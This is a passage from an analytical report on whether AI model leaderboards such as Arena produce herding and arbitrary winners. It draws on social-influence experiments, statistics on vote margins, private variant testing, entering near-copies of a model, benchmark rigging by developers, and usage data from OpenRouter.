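At least part of the effect came from readers changing their minds, rather than from different kinds of readers voting. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could check this because it observed the same users many times. The planted votes drew more people into voting, but there was little sign that these people were especially positive or negative.

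The results also varied by subject, with positive herding in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, information technology and general news. The information technology result is weak evidence about how developers choose software, because voting on a comment is a very different decision. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, wondered whether the asymmetry between positive and negative votes was peculiar to that site.

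Another reason not to expect leaderboards to correct unfairly low ranks in the same way is that developers may never reconsider a model unfairly ranked fortieth. Readers could correct an unfair negative vote because they still saw the comment.

### Ranked lists in real markets

A bestseller list can influence people by showing them what others chose and by drawing their attention to a few names. Cai, Chen and Fang (2007), in *Observational Learning*, tried to separate these effects in a chain of Sichuan restaurants in Beijing, whose menu had about 60 hot dishes and many cold ones.

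At five of the restaurants, some tables had a plaque naming the five dishes that had sold best there the previous week. At four others, some tables had a plaque naming five "sample dishes". These included the top three sellers, but the plaque didn't identify them as popular. The remaining tables at all nine restaurants had no plaque. The researchers recorded orders for a week beforehand to allow for any existing differences between the tables.

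The top-five plaque raised demand for the dishes on it by 13% to 18%, depending on the statistical method. In the version published two years later, Cai and colleagues put the range at 13% to 20%. Naming the dishes without saying they were popular had no significant effect, so diners were responding to the dishes' popularity. There was modest evidence that infrequent customers responded more, as one would expect if regulars already knew what they liked. Diners who saw the ranking also reported enjoying their meals more, so following the crowd may have benefited them. The restaurants kept the rankings after the experiment ended.

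The evidence on software is less conclusive because nobody randomized the rankings. Carare (2012), in *The Impact of Bestseller Rank on Demand*, used daily data on the 100 top-selling apps in Apple's App Store to estimate how an app's rank affects demand for it the next day. Buyers were willing to pay about $4.50 more for a top-ranked app than for the same app without a rank. The effect declined steeply just below the top but remained economically significant for apps in the upper half of the list.

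Duan, Gu and Whinston (2009), in *Informational cascades and software adoption on the Internet*, studied downloads from CNET, a website that offered thousands of free programs with download counts, rankings and reviews. Downloads jumped or dropped when a program's rank changed. User reviews had no effect on downloads of the most popular program, but had more effect on lower-ranked programs the further down they were. Cascade theory predicts this pattern, since people who are following the crowd ignore other information.

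In a preliminary analysis, *Analysis of Herding on the Internet*, Duan, Gu and Whinston (2005) followed programs for removing adware and spyware over 24 days in January 2005. Their estimates imply that an extra million past downloads raised a newly listed program's share of the next day's downloads by about 4.5 percentage points. The effect fell to about 2 points for a program that had been listed for a year, and would disappear about 650 days after listing.

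These estimates account for permanent differences in quality between programs, but a favorable article or a much-improved version could still raise downloads on consecutive days without users copying one another. The early analysis also measured the effect of past downloads rather than rank. It supports the view that popularity leads to more popularity in software markets, but I think the restaurant experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect.

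Download counts also include people who have since stopped using a program. Zhao, Tian and Xue (2020) controlled for the number of downloads in *Herding and Software Adoption* and found that people were more likely to abandon higher-ranked apps after adopting them. A high rank may attract people who would have chosen something else if they had relied on their own judgment, or casual users who would have abandoned any app.

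### Do better options win in the end?

Van de Rijt argues that most of these experiments stopped too early. They show that popularity influences people, but a bad option stays on top only if that influence is strong enough to keep reproducing the majority that caused it.

Suppose that A is worse than B and that 90% of people so far have chosen A. If the next group chooses A 77% of the time, they have clearly been influenced, but they have also reduced A's share. The following group sees a weaker majority and is influenced less. To get locked in, A has to reach a point where the next person's chance of choosing it is at least as high as its share of past choices. Van de Rijt compared the two percentages in several earlier experiments:

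| What people were choosing | Earlier choices for the promoted option | Later choices for it |
|---|---|---|
| Which line matches another in length, when everyone else gives a wrong answer | 100% | 37% |
| The same, when one other person gives the right answer | 87.5% | 9% |
| Which of two urns a ball came from | 90% | 77% |
| Which of two petitions to sign | 99% | 52% |
| Which of two crowdfunding projects to support | 100% | 89% |
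| Which of two identical wines is better | 100% | 66% |

The second figure is lower in every case. The urn experiment is the most informative because it closely follows the cascade model. Participants drew a ball privately, saw earlier guesses and earned money for guessing correctly. In theory they should have copied a long run of identical guesses, but many of them trusted their own ball. They earned less as a result, but their guesses gave later participants useful information.

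Van de Rijt then ran an experiment long enough to see the eventual outcome. He paid 5,068 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to make seven choices between pairs of items, such as wallpapers, pieces of music and environmental proposals. In a control group that saw no popularity counts, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option in each pair. The main group saw counts that initially gave that option a false lead of about 93% to 7%.

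The first hundred people in the main group chose the falsely popular option about half the time. Later participants saw a smaller lead and followed it less. By the end, the better option had won all seven contests, and the overall choices were within five percentage points of those in the control group. This is strong evidence that an early lead does not usually lock in a worse product.

### How long correction takes

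A simple version of van de Rijt's argument shows why the strength of influence matters even when the better option eventually wins. Suppose that 40% of adopters would choose model A if left to themselves, but that 93 of the first 100 happen to choose it. Let s be A's share of adopters so far and w the weight that people give to that share, from 0 (they ignore it) to 1 (they simply follow it). The chance that the next adopter chooses A is:

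$$P(A) = (1-w)\times 0.40 + w \times s$$

If w is 0.5, the next adopter has a 66.5% chance of choosing A. That is below A's 93% share, so the share falls. For any w below 1, it tends toward 40%, but this can be very slow because the gap shrinks in proportion to n^−(1−w), where n is the total number of adopters. On average, B overtakes A after about 1,100 adopters if w is 0.3, about 2,800 if w is 0.5 and about 418,000 if w is 0.8.

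In van de Rijt's experiment, the first hundred participants behaved roughly as if w were 0.3. People adopting AI models may be more easily influenced, because comparing two models takes more work than comparing two wallpapers. If so, B could be obsolete before it catches up. Van de Rijt acknowledges that correction may take a long time and that someone who manipulates popularity could profit in the meantime.

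Music Lab provides mixed evidence that popularity rankings correct themselves. Van de Rijt compared each world's ranking of the songs with their ranking in the independent group, using a correlation that would be 1 if the two orders were identical. In the first experiment, the average correlation rose from 0.63 for the first half of downloads to 0.78 for the second. Random samples from the independent group averaged 0.79 in the second half, so the correction was nearly complete. In the second experiment, where the songs appeared in ranked order, the average rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for the random samples, and the correlation fell in one of the eight worlds. Ranked lists seemed to correct themselves, but less fully in the time available.

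Salganik and colleagues found that unpredictability was fairly stable toward the end of their experiments and thought more participants would have made little difference. Much of their disagreement with van de Rijt comes from what each side measured. Van de Rijt looked at whether the better song came out ahead, while Salganik and colleagues looked at each song's share of downloads. A song could rank first in every world but have 5% of the downloads in one and 15% in another.

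Krumme and colleagues' simulations suggest that these differences in size can persist. They extended the ranked experiment from about 2,500 plays to 100,000. The average difference in a song's share between worlds fell only from about 1.2 points to 0.8, whereas without visible popularity it almost vanished. Success became more unequal, with the Gini coefficient rising to 0.69, but people also downloaded a larger share of the songs they played, so they were finding good songs more often. For AI models, the same pattern would mean that the leading model is usually good but has a much larger lead in usage than its quality justifies.

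### When correction fails

Correction depends on people being able to see the less popular option. Van de Rijt tested this by putting some participants in an artificial social network, where they saw only the options chosen by two earlier participants. If both had chosen the same option, the newcomer automatically got it. The worse option became locked in for two of the seven pairs of options.

The arithmetic shows how powerful this restriction is. If A has a share s, both earlier participants chose A with probability s², and they chose different options with probability 2s(1 − s). If someone who sees both options chooses A with probability p, the newcomer ends up with A with probability:

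$$s^2 + 2s(1-s)p$$

This is greater than s whenever p is more than one half. When A has 93% of the market, 86% of newcomers never see B. Even if 60% of those who see both prefer B, A still gets 92% of the newcomers, so its share barely falls.

In the two pairs that locked in, 54% and 55% of people with a choice picked the worse option, compared with 40% and 31% in the control group. Restricted exposure kept the false lead large, so it continued to influence people's choices. These trials had about 550 participants, far fewer than the main ones, so some of the results might have changed with more time.

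Van de Rijt concludes that lasting bad choices usually come from such restrictions rather than from an overwhelming urge to copy. His conclusion doesn't cover products that become more valuable as more people use them, which can lock in for the reasons Arthur described. A leaderboard doesn't normally hide lower-ranked models, so it is closer to his main experiment than to the restricted one. But if a company's software offers only the three most popular models, or its staff hear only about those, the restricted experiment is more relevant.

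### What carries over to AI models

Copying a popular choice takes little effort in both settings. A Music Lab visitor could click on the top song, and a programmer can often switch to the top model by changing a line of code. Leaderboards also present their options in order, as the second Music Lab experiment did, and they list far more options than its 48 songs, so the effect of rank on what people try should carry over fairly well.

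The experiments apply better to usage rankings, which also record earlier choices, than to Arena or test-based indexes. Adopters may still overlook a good model because it ranks low in votes or tests, but that ranking is less likely to result from earlier copying.

A major difference is that developers use AI models repeatedly and can reconsider their choice. Music Lab visitors could take part only once and had no reason to return to a song. The set of songs also stayed the same throughout each experiment, whereas new AI models come out often. Frequent releases make permanent lock-in less likely, but they also give a better model less time to overcome a bad start.

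AI models can also produce measurable results, such as how many customer complaints a chatbot resolves or how often generated code passes its tests, whereas liking a song is largely a matter of taste. *Culling the herd* (2016), a field experiment on a video-on-demand service, tentatively suggests that ratings may resist herding better when consumers have good outside information about quality. This explanation fits the restaurant result that regular customers seemed to respond less to the ranking, and it implies that leaderboards should matter least to companies that already measure how well models do their work.

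Business buyers have more reason to test than teenagers downloading free songs, but they also have to justify their choices to their bosses. Duan and colleagues describe earlier research that attributes herding among managers to concern for their careers. If a project fails, a manager who picked the top-ranked model can defend the choice by pointing to the ranking, which is harder to do for the ninth-ranked model. Professional buyers may therefore test more carefully and still choose the top-ranked model because it is safer for their careers.

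A more direct test would randomize the ranks that people see when they choose a model. Researchers could take two models with nearly tied scores, rank one first for half the participants and the other first for the rest, and record which model each person tries. They could run the same test on AI agents that select models for a task. A follow-up a month later would show whether the people who started with the top-ranked model were still using it.

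## How much of a top rank is chance or selection

A leaderboard can mislead even if nobody deliberately promotes a worse option, as researchers did in the experiments on popularity. Its top model may be an arbitrary winner, meaning one that would lose first place under equally good data or rules, such as another month of votes from the same kind of voters or another sensible set of scoring weights. An arbitrary winner can still be an excellent model, but its first place is poor evidence that it is better than the model in second.

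### Small leads and few votes

With a 5-point lead on Arena, a model is expected to win only 50.7% of votes against the runner-up. Distinguishing that from a tie takes about 18,500 direct votes between the two models, enough to shrink the 95% margin of error to 0.7 percentage points. Even with that many votes, chance variation would leave the lead undetected half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 38,000 votes.

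Few pairs of models get close to that many votes. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a pair on Arena typically has tens to hundreds of votes, though each model has thousands or tens of thousands overall. The other votes also help rank the pair, because results against shared opponents affect the ratings. But the ratings are very close together. When Hays and colleagues wrote the paper, the top model was winning 58% of its votes against the twentieth, a gap of about 56 points, or an average of three points per place.

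If each rating had a margin of error of 6 points either way, a model that is truly 3 points better than its rival would rank below it about a quarter of the time.

First place can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes whose removal would change the top model. Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough. Both were upsets in which one of the two leading versions of GPT-4 had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The Bradley–Terry method predicts that a top model will beat such opponents nearly every time, so an upset lowers its score more than a loss to a close rival. Without those two votes, the two versions of GPT-4 swapped places.

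This result is less alarming than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues searched for the most influential votes, and a few votes will always decide the order of two models that are almost tied. When they instead deleted 1% of the votes at random, the same model stayed on top in 77% of trials. Random deletion never changed the leader in any of the other datasets they tried. Removing 17 games chosen by their search also changed the top team in a set of 109,892 basketball games.

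MT-bench had the most robust AI ranking in the study, since changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and carefully written questions may be the reason. MT-bench also compared only six models, so the gaps between them may have been larger.

One remedy is to publish a range of ranks for each model and declare ties, as Arena's rank spread already does. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) instead tests the difference between each pair of models directly and counts only the significant differences. With 45 models, each takes part in 44 comparisons, and some differences would look significant by chance. The method therefore requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons.

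Neuhof and Benjamini applied this to a public set of about 140,000 Arena votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro led by 44 points, and its range included only first place. The next seven models were within 19 points of each other, and most of them could have been anywhere from second to eighth. The votes therefore supported a clear winner but provided very little evidence about the order of the next seven models. For about half the models, the ranges matched Arena's own. Most of the others were wider than Arena's. Claude Sonnet 4's range, for example, was 25–35 instead of 27–32.

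Testing for a difference between models after every leaderboard update raises the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference. If two models are equally good and someone tests for a difference after each of 20 equal batches of votes, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps the overall risk below a chosen limit however often people check. It leaves the order of two models undecided until there is enough evidence to separate them.

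Gao and colleagues' method is for test scores, which also vary by chance because a model can answer the same question differently each time. They ran ten models 20 times each on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In 9 of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the one based on all 20, always because three closely matched models changed places. The other models were much easier to separate, and the method settled 41 of the 45 pairs of models after two runs.

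### The best of several attempts

A margin of error is valid only if nobody picked the model because of its score. Suppose a company tests ten equally good private variants and releases the one with the highest rating. Each rating is the true value plus a random error, whose typical size is called the standard error. The ten errors average about zero, but the largest is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero. The largest error averages 0.56 standard errors with two variants and about 2.0 with 27.

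If the standard error is 5 points, the highest of ten scores will be about 8 points too high. If adjacent places are three points apart, that error moves a model up two or three places.

Variants usually differ in quality, so picking the best one is also ordinary product testing. If their true ratings and the random errors each have a standard deviation of 5 points, the variant with the highest score will appear to be about 11 points above average, and half of that lead will be real.

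The other half disappears if the public rating uses only votes cast after the release, because, as Hays and colleagues point out, luck in private testing can't help a model there. If the leaderboard keeps the private votes, the error shrinks gradually as new votes come in. A model with 3,000 private votes keeps half the original error after 3,000 new votes and a tenth after 27,000.

### The dispute over Arena's private tests

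*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 companies and laboratories, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared unusually rarely.

To find private variants, the researchers collected random battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They traced 27 variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Arena's separate image leaderboard had another 16 from Meta. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because models can misidentify their developers.

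The researchers also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance alone can easily produce a 17-point gap. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. A company with several variants can therefore pick one that scored high by chance while there are few votes. Outsiders couldn't see the private scores, so it's unclear how many points any released model gained this way.

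Arena showed some models much more often than others. On its busiest day, a model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the most-shown model from Reka, a small company. More appearances make a model's rating more precise and give its developer more data, because a company that runs its own model can record every prompt sent to it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models that anyone can download received 29.7% combined.

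Arena had also largely stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and almost 90% of open ones. Removing models can distort the ratings of those that remain if the mix of prompts changes. In a simulation with four models, the researchers shifted most of the prompts from one task to another and retired one model halfway through. Two models ended up too high and two too low. The simulated models had very uneven skills (one beat another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second), so the effect on Arena may be smaller. If removals split the models into groups with no matches between them, the Bradley–Terry method can't reliably compare the groups, but the paper doesn't establish that this happened.

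To find out how useful Arena's data is, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, where an AI judge compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

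Training on Arena's prompts therefore greatly improved performance on those prompts but didn't improve MMLU scores. The paper interprets this as a risk of overfitting, meaning that a model learns the peculiarities of a test rather than a general skill. There is some support for this, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. But MMLU measures something quite different from answering open-ended questions. A company whose customers ask questions like those of Arena's visitors might want this training even without a leaderboard.

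LMArena rejected the charge of unfairness in a published response. It said that any company could submit models for testing and that it published scores only for released models. It also objected that the 112% gain was on ArenaHard, which uses an AI judge, and not on the live site. The objection about ArenaHard is fair, but publishing scores only for released models doesn't solve the selection problem, since a company may have released a model because of a lucky private score. How long that luck affects the public score depends on how many new votes the model gets.

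*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that Arena publish every private score permanently, limit the number of variants (for example, to three at a time), remove models on equal terms, and show models more often while their ratings are still uncertain. Arena's policy now acknowledges private testing, but Arena still keeps the scores private, so readers can't tell whether a new model was the only variant tested or the best of twenty.

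### How many hidden attempts a lead can survive

Outsiders who don't know how many variants a company tried can still ask how many would make its published lead unconvincing. Yang and Chen (2026) worked this out for leaderboards based on test scores in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* For instance, a lead might be convincing if the company tried up to 17 variants, but not if it tried 27.

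When a company picks the best-scoring of several variants, how much luck contributes depends on how similar the variants are. On a fixed test, variants that get the same questions right have the same score, so choosing among them gains nothing. The more their mistakes differ, the more chances the company has of a lucky result. In the scenarios Yang and Chen considered, 27 related variants offered as much room for luck as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. A lead would then have to be roughly 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors to be convincing, compared with 1.6 if the company had tested only one model.

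Related models can be less alike than they seem. Yang and Chen trained five variants of Qwen2.5 and scored them on GSM8K and MMLU. Across all the questions, the correlation between variants was 0.90, where 1 would mean that they always succeeded and failed on the same questions. But if a leaderboard gives the two tests equal weight, the correlation between the variants' overall scores is only 0.46. GSM8K has 1,319 questions and MMLU has 14,042, so luck affects the GSM8K score much more, and the variants also agreed much less on GSM8K. The result depends on what counts as luck, since the correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated MMLU's subjects, rather than its individual questions, as a random sample.

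They then checked 394 leads between neighboring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a Hugging Face ranking based on six tests. Only three were statistically convincing, even assuming nobody had tried more than one variant. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. One of the three, the lead for third place, was no longer convincing if the company had tried three or more variants. Whether the lead for first place was convincing depended on how similar the hidden variants were.

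Neighboring models were nearly tied, which isn't surprising in a ranking of 395. Hidden selection still looks like a secondary problem on that leaderboard, because chance alone could explain almost every one-place difference.

### Entering near-copies

A company can get extra chances at a top rank, without any private testing, by publicly entering several copies of the same model. Exact copies would get much the same score on a fixed test, but on Arena different voters judge each copy on different prompts, so the copies' scores differ by chance. Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect.

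In the simplest example from Hays and colleagues, ten companies each enter one equally good model, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one company enters three copies of its model, it has three of the twelve entries and a 25% chance. Adding a copy also changes the competition that the other models face, which can help or hurt the original. Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, the extra chance outweighs this effect for any model that has a realistic but uncertain chance of winning.

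Researchers used a snapshot of Arena from January 1, 2026 to estimate how much adding copies of a model raises its rank. They treated the published ratings as the models' true quality, simulated new votes, and added between one and five copies of each model in turn. On the leaderboards for coding, expert prompts and longer conversations, where pairs of models averaged fewer than 30 votes, a single copy raised some models by about eight places on average. The gain was much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which has more votes per pair. Models at the very top gained little because they had few places left to climb and their ratings were further apart. Copying would therefore change who gets noticed in the middle of a specialized ranking more than who leads the main one.

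Hays and colleagues propose a mechanism called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each company must rank its own models in advance, and no model can score higher than one its company ranked above it. Suppose a company enters two identical copies of a model and ranks copy 1 above copy 2. If the votes give copy 1 a score of 1,510 and copy 2 a score of 1,525, the leaderboard lowers copy 2 to 1,510. If the scores are reversed, nothing changes. In both cases the company's best score is the one copy 1 received, so entering copy 2 doesn't give the company another chance at a high score, even if Arena doesn't know that the models are copies.

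In the simulations, this removed nearly all of the benefit of copying. It also made the overall ranking more accurate, as long as companies knew roughly how good their own models were. If a company gets the order badly wrong, the basic version can keep a good model too low no matter how many votes it receives. A modified version avoids this by ignoring the company's order once the votes clearly separate two models.

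Companies might also have reasons to give a false order. Suppose a company has a strong proprietary model and a slightly weaker open one that could lead the ranking of open models. If the company placed the proprietary model first and that model scored badly by chance, the open one's rank could suffer too, so the company might reverse them. The mechanism also assumes that everyone enters at once. On a live leaderboard, a company could keep adding copies, placing each new one above the last, until one did well.

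People acting in bad faith can also move vote rankings, as *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated on public Arena data. The paper also shows that a model's rank relative to a rival can depend on which other models are present, even if nobody intends it.

### Choosing the tests and the way to combine them

A ranking based on tests can have an arbitrary winner even if every score is correct. Suppose model A scores 90, 60 and 60 on three tests, and model B scores 65 on all of them. A has the higher average, 70 to 65, but B has the higher median and wins two of the three tests. Both orders are reasonable, and more testing won't settle which is correct. The weight given to each test matters too, as the example of Mistral Large 4 showed.

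*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark as an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. A developer can raise a model's score on a test by training it on the test material, and the paper examines how many tests the developer would have to do this for to put the model in first place. It compares four ways of choosing the winner: the average score, the median score, winning a majority of tests against each rival, and the mean win rate, which is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins across all the tests.

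On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with scores for 4,507 models, the typical model would need to train on 22 tasks to come first by mean win rate, 13 by average score, and 12 by median or majority. On MMLU, which has 57 subjects and scores for 22 models, it would need to train on 44.5 subjects by mean win rate and 16 by average score. Average score requires fewer because a very large gain on a few tests can make up for mediocre results elsewhere, whereas a win counts the same however large it is.

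These medians cover all the models, including very weak ones, so a model already near the top would usually need fewer tests. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that when models are ranked by mean win rate, finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is computationally hard in the worst case. They note that this offers little protection in practice, because a good strategy may still be easy to find for a particular leaderboard.

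One weakness of mean win rate is that new entrants can change the order of the top two models. Suppose A beats B on two tests out of three, so A ranks first. Two new models then enter. Both finish behind A and B on the first two tests, but on the third they finish behind B and ahead of A. A now wins six of its nine comparisons and B wins seven, so B takes first place even though neither model's scores have changed. The new entrants would not affect a ranking of A and B by average score. A leaderboard that adopts mean win rate to resist training on its tests may therefore become more sensitive to which models enter.

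A single rank also doesn't show how much a model's position varies from test to test. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 models on MMLU and found that they fell into several distinct groups in high-school macroeconomics but had no detectable differences in abstract algebra. They recommend publishing the overall rank with the range of ranks that a model would probably have on a new test of the same kind. An adopter could then tell a model that is reliably fifth from one that is first on some tasks and twentieth on others.

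### What more data can fix

More votes or test questions reduce ordinary chance, but slowly, because halving a margin of error takes four times as much data. They also reduce the advantage of entering copies and, if the votes are cast after the developer picks a variant, the advantage of picking a lucky one in private testing. But a new model starts with few votes, and it may be replaced before anyone can tell whether its 5-point lead was real.

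In Neuhof and Benjamini's terms, more data narrows the uncertainty about a model's rank on a given task, but the spread of its ranks across tasks may stay as wide as before. More data also doesn't settle which tests to include or how to weight and combine them, and it doesn't correct for a taste that most voters share.

Separate leaderboards for different uses help with that spread and are more relevant to a law firm or a programmer, but they are noisier. A specialized ranking that gets a tenth of the votes has margins of error about three times as wide, so luck and extra copies of a model can affect it more easily.

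Errors that more data can fix usually harm adopters less than those it can't. Chance mostly swaps models that are nearly equal, so someone who picks the wrong one of two models 5 points apart loses almost nothing. A ranking with unsuitable weights can lead a company to a model that is much worse for its work, and a narrow confidence interval doesn't rule this out. Small differences matter more to model builders, because even a meaningless 5-point gap can decide which of them can claim first place.

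## Whether developers adopt what ranks first, and whether it lasts

A meaningless 5-point lead harms adopters only if it changes which model they choose, and the adoption argument also depends on those choices lasting. Interviews and surveys suggest that people mostly use leaderboards to shortlist models. Usage records show that the leading models change every few months, so lasting lock-in to any one model seems uncommon, though customers may be slower to leave a provider. None of this evidence isolates the effect of rank on adoption.

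### How eight researchers chose their models

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, recruited through the University of Waterloo in Canada, about how they choose language models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from other people, and one of them attributed 90% of their usage to such recommendations. Five had barely heard of leaderboards. One had chosen ChatGPT because it was the first model to become popular in the lab.

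The interviewees trusted colleagues more than independent testers, and independent testers more than the companies selling the models. Most knew that companies can train models to do well on fixed tests. Some still found rankings useful for narrowing down which models to consider, and one compared a ranking to "a prior to somehow limit my search space".

Sadeghi and colleagues write that all eight used rankings this way, but their own breakdown lists only three who did. Three is more plausible, because the other five barely knew leaderboards existed. The interviewers also showed everyone examples of leaderboards, so some opinions, including the unanimous preference for public votes over fixed tests, may have formed during the interviews.

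The three specialists in language processing had a reason to follow rankings whether or not they trusted them, because reviewers expected their papers to include comparisons with the best available models. The researchers in other fields reported no such pressure.

Interviews with eight people, six of them students, can't show how common any of this is, but they do show that someone can regularly choose AI models without looking at a leaderboard.

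### Rankings passed on by colleagues

A leaderboard may still indirectly influence people who rely on colleagues, because those colleagues may have read it. Sadeghi et al. did not trace where the recommendations came from, and some reached the interviewees through social media, where people often discuss new rankings.

A little arithmetic shows how far a few readers' influence could spread. Suppose a share f of adopters take whatever model ranks first, a share t test for themselves and pick that model with probability q, and the remaining share c copy a colleague at random. In the long run, the top-ranked model's share of adopters, s, settles at:

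$$s = \frac{f + tq}{1 - c}$$

Suppose 10% of developers follow the ranking, 20% run their own tests and pick the top-ranked model 30% of the time, and 70% copy colleagues. The top-ranked model ends up with 53% of adopters. If the 10% had run their own tests instead, it would have had 30%. The developers who follow the ranking therefore raise the model's share by 23 percentage points, although most adopters would truthfully tell an interviewer that they rely on colleagues.

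The result depends on the ratio of leaderboard readers to people who test. If only 1% followed the ranking and 29% tested, the top-ranked model would have a 32% share, barely more than without a leaderboard. Researchers could find out which case is closer to reality by tracing each person's recommendation back through the people who passed it on, until they reach someone who had read a ranking or run a test.

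Several of the Waterloo interviewees also waited for others to adopt a new model before trying it, which fits the theory that people hold back when they lose little by waiting.

### A first filter for business buyers

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 chief information officers in 15 industries and talked to more than two dozen buyers for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*. They found that companies increasingly used outside rankings such as LM Arena as an initial filter, much as they had long used analysts' reports to shortlist other software. The companies then ran their own trials and collected feedback from staff.

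This fits the Music Lab result that popularity had more effect on which songs people tried than on which they kept. But Wang and colleagues did not estimate how many purchases would have been different without the rankings. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. The officers were also describing their own decisions, and people like to present their decisions as careful.

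People who use a leaderboard to narrow their options can end up simply choosing the top model when they can't interpret the scores. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) describes interviews with 18 people working across the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers. Even the technical staff found leaderboards hard to use and did not know common tests such as MMLU. They said that raw scores would incline them to pick the highest-scoring model, even over one that would do the job equally well and fit the city's other values better. They were predicting their own behavior, but they are the people who make such choices.

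Companies also choose products for reasons other than rank. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports on a later Andreessen Horowitz survey of 100 executives at very large companies, in which 65% preferred AI products from established suppliers when these were available. The executives cited trust, simpler purchasing and a better fit with their existing systems.

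*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models in a set of 66,909 on Hugging Face. The top 10% by monthly downloads had a median of 451 words of documentation, against 234 for the bottom 80%. The two groups differed negligibly in whether their listings included test results as structured data. Adopters may have seen the scores elsewhere, so this is weak evidence about leaderboards' influence. The gap in documentation length also doesn't show that writing more attracts users, since the maker of a popular model has more reason to explain it.

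### Usage after a new release

An event study could measure the effect of rank more directly by comparing a model's usage just before and just after its rank changes, while its quality and price stay the same. The main studies of demand for AI models instead follow new releases, when rank, quality, price and publicity change together.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily usage on OpenRouter from January to April 2025, around the release of three models. Usage of each rose quickly and settled within a few weeks. One was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first Google model to lead a variety of tests. Adopters can move fast, but they may have been responding to the test scores, the news coverage or what they found when they tried the model.

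Developers don't always adopt the model that scores highest. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more usage than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini scored 72.9% on a coding test called Aider and Claude scored 60.4% without its extended reasoning. Gemini was also cheaper, at $1.25 per million input tokens compared with $3. Part of the explanation is that Google at first limited how much people could use Gemini. Fradkin also suggests that Claude may have had strengths the tests missed, a better reputation or a closer fit with particular coding tools.

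A larger study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It matched usage on OpenRouter with models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on a scale from 0 to 1. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but about 90% of tokens went to models scoring 0.6 or less, and the median was 0.44. The average score was 0.51 for models used in programming and 0.32 for those used in translation.

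Most usage therefore doesn't go to the model with the highest score, largely because cheaper ones are good enough for many jobs. The ranking could still influence these choices. For example, a company might look for the cheapest model that scores at least 0.4, and an error in the index could lead it to choose the wrong one, regardless of which model ranks first.

Adopters also seem to switch mostly between models of the same type, either open (anyone can download them) or proprietary. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a New York University thesis, analyzed 27 weeks of usage of 53 models, grouped into products by company and market segment. It estimates that if the price of a leading product rose by 10%, usage of another product of the same type would rise by about 1.3%, compared with less than 0.1% for a product of the other type. The ratio is about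 15 to 1, with a plausible range of 10 to 49, and depends on an assumption about how much AI usage takes place outside OpenRouter.

If people respond to rank as they do to price, a proprietary model that takes first place on an overall leaderboard may win customers mainly from other proprietary models. Lisk's analysis included only one Arena rating for each model, collected at the end of the period. These ratings can help account for differences in quality between models, but they can't show what happens when a model moves up or down.

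### How long the leaders last

On OpenRouter, the most-used model usually kept its position for only a few months, according to Demirer and colleagues. The ten most-used models of December 2025 had about 60% of usage that month, up from about 30% in September, and none of them had been released as of February. The leading companies changed too. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% in early 2025, Google's rose above 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took a large share from both after late August.

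This is hard to reconcile with widespread lock-in to individual models, but falling shares exaggerate how much people switch. In Lisk's data, total weekly usage roughly tripled in six months. A model that began with 30% of usage and kept the same weekly token volume would have ended with about 10%. New customers choosing new models can change the ranking even if existing customers never switch.

Some adopters did switch, though. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose.

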